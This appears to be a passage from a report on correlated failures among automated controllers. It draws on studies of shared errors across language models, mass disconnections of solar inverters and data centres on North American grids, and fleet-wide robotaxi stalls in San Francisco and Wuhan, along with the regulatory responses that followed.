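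In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write solutions to 224 programming contest problems and combined the solutions by majority vote. Groups of five solutions from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups from a single model achieved 24%. Failures also coincided more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values that a problem allowed. This suggests that controllers may be more prone to failing together in an outage, when inputs are likely to be unusual, although contest problems differ greatly from running traffic or power grids.

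*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of language models, used multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices, and 42% among 349 models on another, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, so a customer would have gained almost no diversity by buying both, even though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

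These percentages measure how alike two models' errors are when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate them, since two models that both give the right answer to a wrongly marked question would count as sharing an error. A simulation in the same paper comes closer to measuring joint failure across a population. In it, twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so model error does not account for the whole gap.

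Accuracy complicates such comparisons, because two good models will agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score of the form

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version, agreement means both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer, and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

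Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. But Nogueira and colleagues found that, in code, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, perhaps because strong models avoid the simple errors that weak ones share. It is therefore unclear whether failures will become more correlated as models improve, even if all failures become rarer.

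*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured joint failure directly in two classical learning algorithms of very different design, both trained to grade the severity of computer-network alerts. Each was wrong on just under 20% of 82,332 cases. Both were wrong on 13.4%, about three and a half times the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The algorithms had learned from the same data and used the same inputs, which probably affected their joint error rate more than their difference in design did. More than half of the combined system's errors came when the two agreed, so a rule that called in a person only when they disagreed would have missed those errors.

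*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites that result and tests pairs of language-model agents that either share a model or use different ones. The first agent handled a retail or financial task and handed over to the second, and fixed code checked whether each had followed its rules. The first agent always ran on the same Mistral model. Each row of the table covers 6,000 tasks.

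| Second agent's model | Both failed | Both would fail if independent | Only the first failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 36.3% | 14.6% | 3.2% |
| Smaller model, same company | 38.2% | 19.9% | 1.1% |
| Model from another company | 33.1% | 14.0% | 4.8% |

When the two agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. The first agent's mistakes may have caused some of the second's, but the pattern also appeared when the agents worked in parallel without seeing each other's output. Using different models reduced the association between failures, and using models from different companies made no reliable further difference. The last column is the most useful for choosing a backup. The smaller model was different from the first agent's but weaker, and it succeeded on a smaller share of the tasks the first agent had failed than a second copy of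 the first agent's model did.

### Wrong answers and lost service

All of these measurements concern wrong answers rather than loss of service. If one of three models gives a controller a wrong answer, the other two can outvote it, but a network failure that cuts off all three leaves no answers to vote on. Ron and colleagues say that their experiment does not test outages.

The two kinds of correlation can occur separately. Models with a low similarity score may still share a data centre and fail together in an outage. Copies of one model share its blind spots even if they run on different continents.

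Ma and colleagues make a similar distinction for digital control systems in nuclear plants. They treat identical failures in redundant copies of software as common-cause failures in the traditional sense. When the failure of one digital system disables many components, they recommend modelling that dependency explicitly instead of including it in a statistical factor. By this standard, the β for the delivery robots is a stopgap. Once the operator knows that all the robots use one cloud region, the risk model should include that region with its own failure rate.

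Shared errors can still make an outage worse. When a fleet of robotaxis loses its network, each car has to use its onboard software to choose where to stop. If the cars' software has a shared weakness, such as treating a fire station's driveway as a parking space, many cars may make the same bad choice at once.

### The case for and against diversity

Suppose the company with 1,000 robots divides them equally between two cloud suppliers, each of which has an outage on one day in 1,000, independently of the other. Half of the fleet now stops on about one day in 500, and all of it on one day in a million. Outages still stop an average of one robot a day. Dividing the fleet makes outages smaller but more frequent, which helps only if stopping the whole fleet does more than twice the harm of stopping half of it. Letting each robot switch to the other supplier helps more, because a robot then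 stops only when both suppliers fail.

The trade-off is worse if the second supplier is less reliable. If it has an outage one day in 200, average losses rise from one robot a day to three, although the whole fleet stops only one day in 200,000.

Diversity also costs money. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that N independent programs cost around N times as much as one, and adds that language models have made them much cheaper to write. The operator still has to test and maintain each version. Knight and Leveson noted that redundancy can lower reliability, because it adds components that may fail.

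Mixing models can also reduce accuracy. No combination in Nogueira and colleagues' study beat the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. This was despite at least one of the fifteen answering correctly on 98.4% of the questions. An operator who can identify the best model in advance will often do better by using it alone.

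It is also hard to prove that diversity is working in the systems that need it most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish independence at the reliability that life-critical software requires. In practice, for example, US aviation rules allow critical systems about one failure in a billion hours, and no test programme runs long enough to observe joint failures that rare. Knight and Leveson suggested copying hardware designers, who look for specific common causes and change the design to remove them. Removing a cause lowers the average number of failures as well as the number of joint ones.

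The best argument for sharing is that a large supplier may be much more reliable than anything its customers could run themselves. Suppose 1,000 shops with one robot each can either run their own servers, which fail independently on one day in 100, or all use a cloud service that fails on one day in 1,000. An average of ten robots would stop each day if the shops ran their own servers, compared with one if they used the cloud service. If harm is proportional to the number of stopped robots, sharing cuts the average harm to a tenth.

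If harm instead grows with the square of the number of machines that stop on the same day, the ranking reverses. The shops' own servers then cause an average harm of about 110 units a day (10² plus about 10 for daily variation), while the cloud causes 1,000² units once in 1,000 days, an average of 1,000 a day. Robots that deliver parcels to separate shops are probably close to the proportional case, since one late parcel does little to delay another. Stopped cars in a city are closer to the squared case, because each one also blocks the trucks coming to tow the rest.

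## Inverters and data centres that disconnected from the grid together

The best-measured cases of many automatic devices disconnecting from a shared supporting system at once come from electricity grids, where instruments record voltage and frequency continuously. The devices are solar inverters and the backup power systems of data centres. Each follows fixed rules with settings that an engineer chose, and none is a learned controller, so these cases are good evidence of what happens when many devices share a setting but only indirect evidence about AI controllers.

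### Solar inverters

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. To protect itself, it stops when the voltage or frequency leaves a set range. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in Southern California spread to a mountain pass full of high-voltage lines and caused a series of short circuits, or faults. Protective equipment correctly cut off the faulty lines within a fraction of a second, but about 1,200 megawatts (MW) of solar generation also stopped, according to the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). The report is by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's main grids.

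Most of the lost output came from inverters that misread the frequency. A fault can abruptly shift the timing of the voltage wave. At 60 hertz (Hz), one cycle takes 16.7 milliseconds. If a fault delays the wave by an eighteenth of a cycle, that cycle takes 17.6 milliseconds, and an inverter that calculates the frequency from a single cycle gets 56.8 Hz. The affected inverters were set to stop immediately below 57 Hz, so they stopped even though the grid's true frequency had hardly changed. Most of the remaining loss came from inverters that paused because the voltage had left their normal operating range.

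The Troutman Energy Report (2017) summarised NERC's recommendation that owners reconfigure their inverters. Manufacturers proposed that inverters wait briefly before tripping on frequency, so that a short distortion could pass. This seems to have solved the problem, as inverters did not trip on false frequency readings when the Canyon 2 fire caused faults in the same region in October 2017. However, their voltage settings still made them stop, and the grid lost 900 MW.

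On 9 May 2021, a transformer fault at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas, caused the state's grid to lose more than 1,100 MW of solar output, some of it up to 200 miles away (NERC, 2021). Inverters stopped for several reasons, including overvoltage protection and loss of synchronism with the grid. A larger event followed near Odessa in June 2022.

| Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|
| Blue Cut fire, August 2016 | about 1,200 MW |
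| Canyon 2 fire, October 2017 | 900 MW |
| San Fernando, July 2020 | about 1,000 MW |
| Odessa, May 2021 | more than 1,100 MW |
| Vincent, March 2024 | 1,046 MW, including wind |
| Red Butte, May 2024 | 532 MW |
| Windhub, May 2024 | 698 MW, including wind and batteries |

An engineer gave the San Fernando figure on a Western Power Pool podcast. The 2024 figures come from *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* by WECC, which monitors reliability on the western grid.

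The losses did not clearly shrink in eight years, which is discouraging, but the table makes the remedy's record look somewhat worse than it was. Solar capacity grew so much over the period that the 1,046 MW lost in 2024 was a much smaller share of the total than the 1,200 MW lost in 2016. The table also omits the events that better settings prevented, because investigators only study losses that happen.

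Most of the changes were also voluntary for a long time. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, did not order NERC to write a full set of reliability standards for inverters until 2023, seven years after Blue Cut. NERC submitted the second of three batches in November 2025 (FERC, 2026). *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali and Davis, 2026) reported that in July 2026 NERC was still revising the standard on ride-through, the ability to keep operating through a short disturbance, to add a narrow exemption for some inverters connected by direct-current lines. The events in the table therefore mainly show the effect of voluntary recommendations, which did not work very well.

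### Six faults in 82 seconds

Data centres have the opposite role on the grid, since they consume power instead of supplying it, but their equipment disconnects in much the same way. The computers draw their electricity through an uninterruptible power supply, which takes over almost instantly when the voltage drops. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how the common designs differ:

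- A battery system carries the computers through the dip and returns them to the grid soon after the voltage recovers.
- A diesel rotary system runs on a spinning flywheel while an engine starts, and typically stays off the grid until staff switch it back by hand.
- A counting scheme, which an owner can add to a battery system, moves the whole site to backup power after a certain number of dips, typically three in one minute. The site stays there until staff reconnect it.

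A counting scheme makes sense for a single site because several dips in quick succession suggest a problem with the grid, and batteries can cover only short interruptions.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in an area with many data centres. Many faults on overhead lines are temporary, so utilities set their equipment to reconnect a line automatically a few times before leaving it disconnected. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect the line caused another short circuit, for a total of six faults in 82 seconds. Protective equipment cleared each fault within 66 milliseconds, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal each time.

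About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. The area lost about 1,500 MW in all. NERC found that data centres' own equipment disconnected all of this demand. It attributed most of the loss to the interaction between the reconnection attempts and the counting schemes.

Disconnecting after a set number of voltage dips removes the variety that usually helps to prevent simultaneous failures. In the threshold model described earlier, devices with different voltage thresholds trip at different depths of dip. But nearly any detector will count a dip to 40% of normal voltage, so a site set to disconnect after three dips will do so on the third, however sensitive its detector. Sites with the same count and time window therefore disconnect together.

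NERC's timings also show how easily two sensible settings can conflict. If the utility had waited another 45 seconds before its second attempt to reconnect the line, and kept the later intervals the same, there would never have been three dips within one minute, and a scheme with the typical settings would not have operated. The longer wait would have slightly lengthened outages on lines with temporary faults. NERC advised grid operators to consider sensitive customers when setting up automatic reconnection.

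### 22 July 2026

Two years later, the same region had a much larger event, in which nearly 4,000 MW of data-centre demand disconnected in the territory of the Virginia utility Dominion. That figure comes from PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington DC. Most of the other details come from *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), which includes Dominion's preliminary findings. A conductor on a 230-kilovolt line had pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat.

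Once again, the line's equipment tried to reconnect it several times. The timings were almost identical to those of 2024.

| Seconds after the first fault | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate attempt | 0.5 | within about a second |
| Next attempt, at each end of the line | 16 and 21 | 16 and 21 |
| Final attempt, at each end of the line | 76 and 82 | 76 and 81 |
| Largest drop in demand | 16 (1,260 MW) | 24 (2,970 MW) |
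| Later drop in demand | none of similar size | 91 (1,099 MW) |

After NERC's review, this line was still reconnecting in the pattern that had triggered the counting schemes in 2024. Those schemes may have caused the 2026 losses, but PJM says only that the likely cause was how sites respond to voltage disturbances.

The two drops reported for 2026 add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM puts the total at approximately 3,800 MW. Demand across PJM's territory fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, while Dominion reported a fall of 3,869 MW in its own zone. Some of the demand that disconnected first may have returned before the rest disconnected, although neither company gives this as the reason for the discrepancy. On Dominion's figures, the zone lost 22% of its demand in about a minute and a half.

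The drop of 2,970 MW had a common cause. The same faults lowered the voltage at sites across the area, so one data centre's disconnection did not have to trigger another's. PJM describes the drop of 1,099 MW as a consequence of the earlier one, which makes it a cascade. When demand drops, less power flows through the lines and the voltage rises. Equipment that had been supporting the voltage on a heavily loaded grid now raised it too far, and sites that had stayed connected through the dips disconnected because of the high voltage.

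This is close to the evidence required in the background section, a later failure that would not have happened without the earlier one, but it is not conclusive. The drop of 1,099 MW came only ten seconds after the last attempt to reconnect the line, so some of those sites may have been reacting to further dips rather than to the high voltage. Dominion preliminarily concluded that the data centres disconnected "during the reclosing events". Records showing which limit triggered the disconnection at each site would settle the question.

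The cascade stopped after one round. As the voltage rose, protective equipment disconnected several capacitor banks, which raise voltage. Two reactors, which lower voltage, came into service. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, rising voltage caused disconnections that raised the voltage further until the grid collapsed, although mainly generators disconnected there.

### Protection that worked as designed

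The data centres switched to backup power and their computers kept running. A company whose software agents used a model hosted in one of them would probably have noticed nothing. The problem was confined to the grid, which suddenly had far more generation than demand.

In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, published in POWER Magazine, Shalin Savalia calls the event "thousands of those small successes" happening at once. Savalia designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services but was writing in a personal capacity. He explains that switching to batteries costs a site almost nothing, while losing a rack of computers is very expensive, so a designer who considers only the site will choose cautious settings. This was harmless when data centres were a small part of demand. Then the industry copied its reference designs from campus to campus, and sites with the same design disconnected together.

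Engineers who protect power lines avoid this by grading their devices, so that the one closest to a fault operates first and the others operate only if the fault persists. Data centres have many near-identical devices with no such order among them. PJM's engineers were more critical of the individual settings than Savalia was. "They should not disconnect from the grid," said Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, because the fault was routine and the line's protection had cleared it correctly. Both views can be right, since a setting that is reasonable for one building may be a poor choice when two hundred buildings use it.

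An AI controller could easily reproduce this pattern. A developer who trains a building's energy controller to protect that building will reward it for leaving the grid early, and the controller will not encounter in training what happens when every other building does the same. Investigators would then have a harder job than NERC had in 2024, when the data-centre owners could tell it that their protection schemes disconnected after three voltage disturbances.

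The cases are also relevant to the last of the four claims in the background, that a joint response damages the supporting system. The July 2026 response did not damage the grid, but it certainly disturbed it and apparently caused more sites to disconnect.

### How much harm the events did

The grid absorbed every one of these events. In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes, and NERC judged that neither the frequency nor the voltage had reached a dangerous level. In July 2026 the frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. PJM corrected the imbalance between generation and demand within nine minutes, well inside the thirty that the standard allows, and customers moved their load back to the grid within half an hour.

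Frequency does not look like the most urgent problem on the eastern grid, which could probably lose much more demand before frequency rose too far. If frequency rises in proportion to the demand lost, a loss of 10,000 MW would raise it to about 60.24 Hz, based on the 2026 figures. PJM's draft rules would expect data centres to run normally up to 61.2 Hz. The relationship is only roughly proportional, and the same loss would have a greater effect on a smaller grid such as the one in Texas.

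Voltage is harder to extrapolate because it depends on where the demand was lost. Dominion's two clusters of data centres in northern Virginia can draw about 4,250 MW and 2,190 MW at their separate peaks, so very large losses can occur within a few miles of one another. The 2026 disturbance also apparently spread through changes in voltage. NERC notes that grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large generator, but not for the sudden loss of this much demand.

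The trend in these losses is more concerning than the damage they have caused so far. Dominion's zone lost about 1,500 MW of demand in July 2024, about 1,500 MW on 17 February 2025, and about 3,800 MW in July 2026. Savalia's article in POWER Magazine reports that NERC counted two losses of more than 1,000 MW initiated by data centres across North America in 2025, and many smaller ones. Three events in one zone are too few to establish a rate of growth, but if sites keep the same settings while more of them are built close together, a single fault will disconnect more demand each year.

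Savalia lists several drawbacks to making data centres ride through disturbances. A disturbance reaches further into the building before the backup takes over, which puts more strain on equipment. Owners have to share their settings with grid planners, install recorders and run tests that move the voltage up and down by 10% while the computers are working. Some equipment needs new firmware from its manufacturer, some needs a redesign that takes years, and some existing sites cannot be made to ride through disturbances. The owner pays for most of this, while the benefit goes largely to other users of the grid. A voluntary scheme is therefore unlikely to be enough, as the slow progress with inverters also suggests.

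### Rules for riding through disturbances

Until 2026, NERC's reliability standards did not apply to data centres. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, listing seven actions in areas such as modelling, testing and protection. The alert went to the utilities and grid operators that NERC already oversees, which had until 3 August to respond, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The largest event so far occurred on 22 July, before responses were due.

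On 16 July, six days before the event, FERC ordered NERC to file the first mandatory standards for data centres and similar customers by 31 December 2026, and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) explains that voluntary timetables offered too little certainty while demand from data centres was growing so fast. NERC moved faster than the order required. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that NERC's standards passed a final industry ballot in October. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November.

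The new standards would apply to sites that draw at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kilovolts or more. An earlier draft set the limit at 20 MW. The higher limit spares small operators a lot of paperwork, but it doesn't account for correlated failures across sites. Forty sites of 49 MW each, all copied from one design, would fall outside the standards but could still disconnect together, cutting demand by nearly 2,000 MW.

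This first set of standards also omits the most important requirement, which is what disturbance a data centre must ride through. It covers connection studies, data for models, communication with grid operators and the coordination of protective equipment. PJM expects NERC to add minimum requirements for voltage and frequency in 2027. A draft NERC paper recommends using the rules in Texas as the baseline, according to Mark Henry of the Texas reliability organisation in *Large Load Risk*.

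Texas's rules took effect on 1 August 2026. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) compares them with PJM's similar proposal. During a deep voltage dip, a site may reduce its demand as far as it needs to, but it must return to more than 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. A battery system could comply by switching over and back, but a site that waits for staff to reconnect it could not. The requirement would therefore rule out the counting schemes of 2024 unless the final text makes an exception for repeated dips.

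Local rules differ most on repeated dips. Dominion requires new customers of this kind to ride through at least six reconnection attempts lasting 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which closely matches what happened in July 2024. American Electric Power, another utility in PJM's territory, requires riding through only two consecutive disturbances. A scheme that disconnects a site on the third dip would meet American Electric Power's minimum but still take the site off the grid in a repeat of 2024.

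Older sites are the main gap. The Texas rules exempt data centres that were running, or had permission to start, by 14 November 2025, and many that had signed a connection agreement by then. Texas will not fully enforce the requirement for moderate dips, to between 50% and 80% of normal voltage, until 2028. The September draft from PJM (2026) puts sites that had started a connection study or signed a connection agreement before 1 November 2026 in a separate transitional class. The Texas exemptions are understandable, because refitting a working data centre is expensive, but they mean that the rules will at first limit the growth of the problem more than they reduce it. Alan Cooper, whose company sells ride-through equipment, wrote in November that the first sites built to the Texas standard were about to open (Cooper (2026), *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect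 reliability*). How well they perform will not be clear until there have been several real faults.

Like training on simulated outages, a ride-through rule would not by itself spread the failures out. The rule sets the mildest disturbance at which a site may disconnect, and the cheapest design disconnects as soon as the rule allows. Regulators could assign different limits to different sites beyond the common minimum, much as engineers already give the protective devices on a power line different trip settings. They would also have to stagger when sites reconnect. NERC warns that a large block of demand returning without control can also unbalance the grid, and PJM plans in early 2027 to write limits on how fast sites may reconnect.

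## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together

Robotaxis provide the most direct evidence of deployed AI controllers failing together. Much of their driving behaviour is learned, whereas inverters and data-centre power systems follow fixed settings. Waymo's cars stopped across San Francisco in December 2025, and cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan in March 2026. The records are much poorer than those for the grid because the companies hold most of the useful data.

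### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to as many as 130,000 customers (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025), and many traffic signals went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits until someone answers.

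Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services in the state, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, though Waymo said some of these were due to ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

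The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency filed on behalf of the police, the fire department and the emergency managers as well. Combining it with Waymo's gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First dark signals; Waymo's cars cope |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo blocking traffic |
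| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual volume |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives most reports of stopped cars |

The fleet coped with dark traffic signals for about five hours, so the signal outage did not stop it directly. Problems began when too many cars needed help from the same remote staff. Suspending the service helped only slowly, presumably because the cars still had to drive through the same streets to park or return to their depots.

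Mobile-network trouble may have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, raised the possibility that the cars could not reach their remote staff at all. A complete loss of contact doesn't fit the later evidence, since enough requests arrived to create a backlog. A patchy network could still have lengthened the delays, but Waymo's explanation mentions only the backlog.

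Other robotaxi fleets offer little basis for comparison. Smart Cities Dive reported that Elon Musk said the outage had not affected Tesla's robotaxis, but those cars had human drivers on board. Amazon's Zoox was running only a small service for invited passengers.

### How a queue can stop half a fleet

A backlog of help requests can build up quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 cars each meet a dark signal every two minutes and ask for help 5% of the time. The fleet then makes 400 crossings and 20 requests a minute. If the staff can answer 10 requests a minute, the queue at first grows by 10 cars a minute.

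The growth slows because a waiting car makes no new requests. When n cars are waiting, the rest make

requests per minute = (800 − n) / 40

About 210 cars are waiting after half an hour and 310 after an hour. The queue eventually levels off at 400 cars, half the fleet, because new requests have by then fallen to 10 a minute, the number that the staff can answer. Each car then waits about 40 minutes for an answer.

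The same staff could keep up with 300 cars, which would make at most 7.5 requests a minute. With 1,600 cars, the queue would level off at 1,200, three times as many as with 800. A company that doubles its fleet without adding staff may therefore have no problem in a small outage and a very large problem in the next one. Waymo similarly explained that it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

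The crossing rate in the illustration is far too high for San Francisco. The imaginary cars would cross 7,000 dark signals in under 18 minutes, while Waymo's cars took most of a day. If so few crossings created a backlog, then Waymo's staff were able to answer far fewer requests than in the illustration, its cars sent requests much more often, or the requests came in bursts. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to say how many remote operators the company had for each car.

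The order in which staff answer requests also affects how long cars stay stopped. Smith noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. If staff first answer a car at the back of a line, that car still cannot move, and the answer may be out of date by the time it can. He suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone.

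The event was a mixture of a common-cause failure and a cascade. The power cut knocked out traffic signals across the area, which led many cars to send requests for help independently of one another. Some cars then stopped because of other stopped cars or the traffic jams those cars had made worse.

The outage is weaker evidence about distribution shift, the mismatch between training and use. Waymo says that its cars recognised and crossed dark signals in the vast majority of cases. It describes the checks as "protocols" that it established, which suggests that people wrote the rule about waiting for an answer. If so, the learned driving worked fairly well and the fallback failed. Engineers could have calculated the risk of a backlog in advance from the size of the fleet, the number of staff and the rate of requests.

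### Effects on emergency services

SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them involved several cars. In seven, stopped Waymos blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes its records miss many cases because staff were busy keeping services running.

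In the most serious known delay, a stopped Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. City staff called the company's hotline for emergency crews at 5:28 p.m. to have the car moved, and at 5:55 they were still asking when help would arrive. In all, dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis.

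The hotline should have been a second fallback when a car and its remote helper could not resolve a problem. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The two fallbacks were therefore not independent.

The substation fire comes closest to the last of the four claims in the background, that the controllers' joint response damages the supporting system or the fallback. Firefighters had to move a Waymo before more crews could reach the fire, which had caused the power cut. This resembles the invented example of robotaxis blocking a repair van, but it shows only a small delay from one car, and it happened more than two hours before the surge in requests. SFMTA does not say whether the delay prolonged the outage.

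There is stronger evidence that the stopped cars damaged the fallback by taking up the time of firefighters and dispatchers, the people the city needed most in an outage. But SFMTA warns that the effect of the cars is difficult to separate from that of the power cut, and San Francisco would have had serious traffic jams that evening even without robotaxis.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police said that nobody was hurt and that they suspected a system failure, but they did not say which system.

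In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), one passenger said that customer service had blamed a network fault. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 published a fuller explanation a hundred days after the event, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). According to that article, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made them stop where they were. Between 80 and 100 cars stopped on main roads, and several other vehicles rear-ended them.

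If this explanation is right, Wuhan is a more direct example of a shared supporting system failing than San Francisco, because losing the link was enough to stop a car without a queue building up first. However, the article gives no source for it. The city's transport bureau promised in April to publish the results of its investigation, but FintecDaily reported in early September that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

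It is also unclear why only part of the fleet stopped. Caixin Global reported that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan in late 2024, so 80 to 100 would be less than a tenth of them. Perhaps the fault affected only one group of servers or one mobile operator, and separation within the system limited the damage. Or perhaps most of the fleet was parked at nine in the evening, and nearly every car on the road stopped. These explanations have opposite implications for the safety of a larger fleet. Baidu could show which is right by publishing how many cars were driving at 8:57 p.m. and how many of them lost contact.

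Some passengers got help much faster than others. One reached customer service within seconds of pressing the emergency button, got out and walked away. Another said that the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and that he rang the official number more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A passenger on an elevated road was stuck for nearly two hours. An overloaded help line would explain the difference, but so would faulty equipment in some cars.

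Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. The Chinese authorities also froze new robotaxi permits, which affected Baidu's competitors too. The freeze was easing by July, when Momenta, another self-driving developer, obtained a licence to test robotaxis in Shenzhen (Tessier, 2026, *Robotaxis en Chine*). San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, also described authorisations as back in force. Apollo Go returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan in early August. Users in one of them could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

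### When stopping is safe

Stopping is a sensible response when a single car can't determine how to proceed, because a moving car can kill someone, while a stationary one on a city street usually delays other drivers by a minute or two. But even a single car that stops on a fast road may cause a crash, and its passenger may have no safe way to leave.

When a self-driving car cannot continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard. The industry classes a car as Level 4 if it can bring itself to safety without a person taking over. In Smith's view, a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably doesn't qualify.

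The risk also depends on how many cars stop at once. Suppose a city has 1,000 junctions, a stopped car blocks the junction it is in, and an ambulance can choose between two routes that cross ten junctions each and share none. One car stopped at a random junction has a 1% chance of blocking the first route, and if it does, the ambulance can take the second. If 100 cars stop at different random junctions, each route has about a 65% chance of being blocked, and both are blocked about 42% of the time, which a test of one car would never reveal.

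The illustration overstates the danger in one way, because real stopped cars often leave room to pass, but it also understates the danger because robotaxis cluster on busy streets and a jam behind one junction can block the next. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem."

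Driving on without confirmation is also risky, because a remote worker who checks a dark junction may occasionally prevent a crash, which can be much worse than a delay. How much a company should relax the check depends on how often the worker's answer differs from what the car would have done. If the two almost always agree, the check adds little safety and could stop a fleet. Waymo presumably knows this figure, but its public explanations don't include it.

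A better fallback might be for each car to drive slowly to the nearest place where it blocks nobody. The onboard software would have to do this without remote help, and there would have to be enough such places for the whole fleet. A hundred cars that all chose the same side street would create a new jam, so the company would need to assign places in advance or have each car choose at random among several.

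### Waymo's changes and 4 July 2026

In response to the December outage, Waymo added a way to mark a region as having a blackout. This gives the cars more context, so they ask less often. In the queue illustration, if cars asked at 2% of signals instead of 5%, requests would fall from 20 a minute to 8, and the staff could keep up. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. At the March hearing, it described better training for hotline staff and a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

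These changes suit another power cut, but the next large disruption was a traffic jam. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's fireworks celebrations, and dozens of Waymos got stuck (see the background section). A long line of them blocked a connecting road in the Presidio, a park near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026). Nobody needed to mark a blackout region, and an alert tied to dark traffic signals would have helped little.

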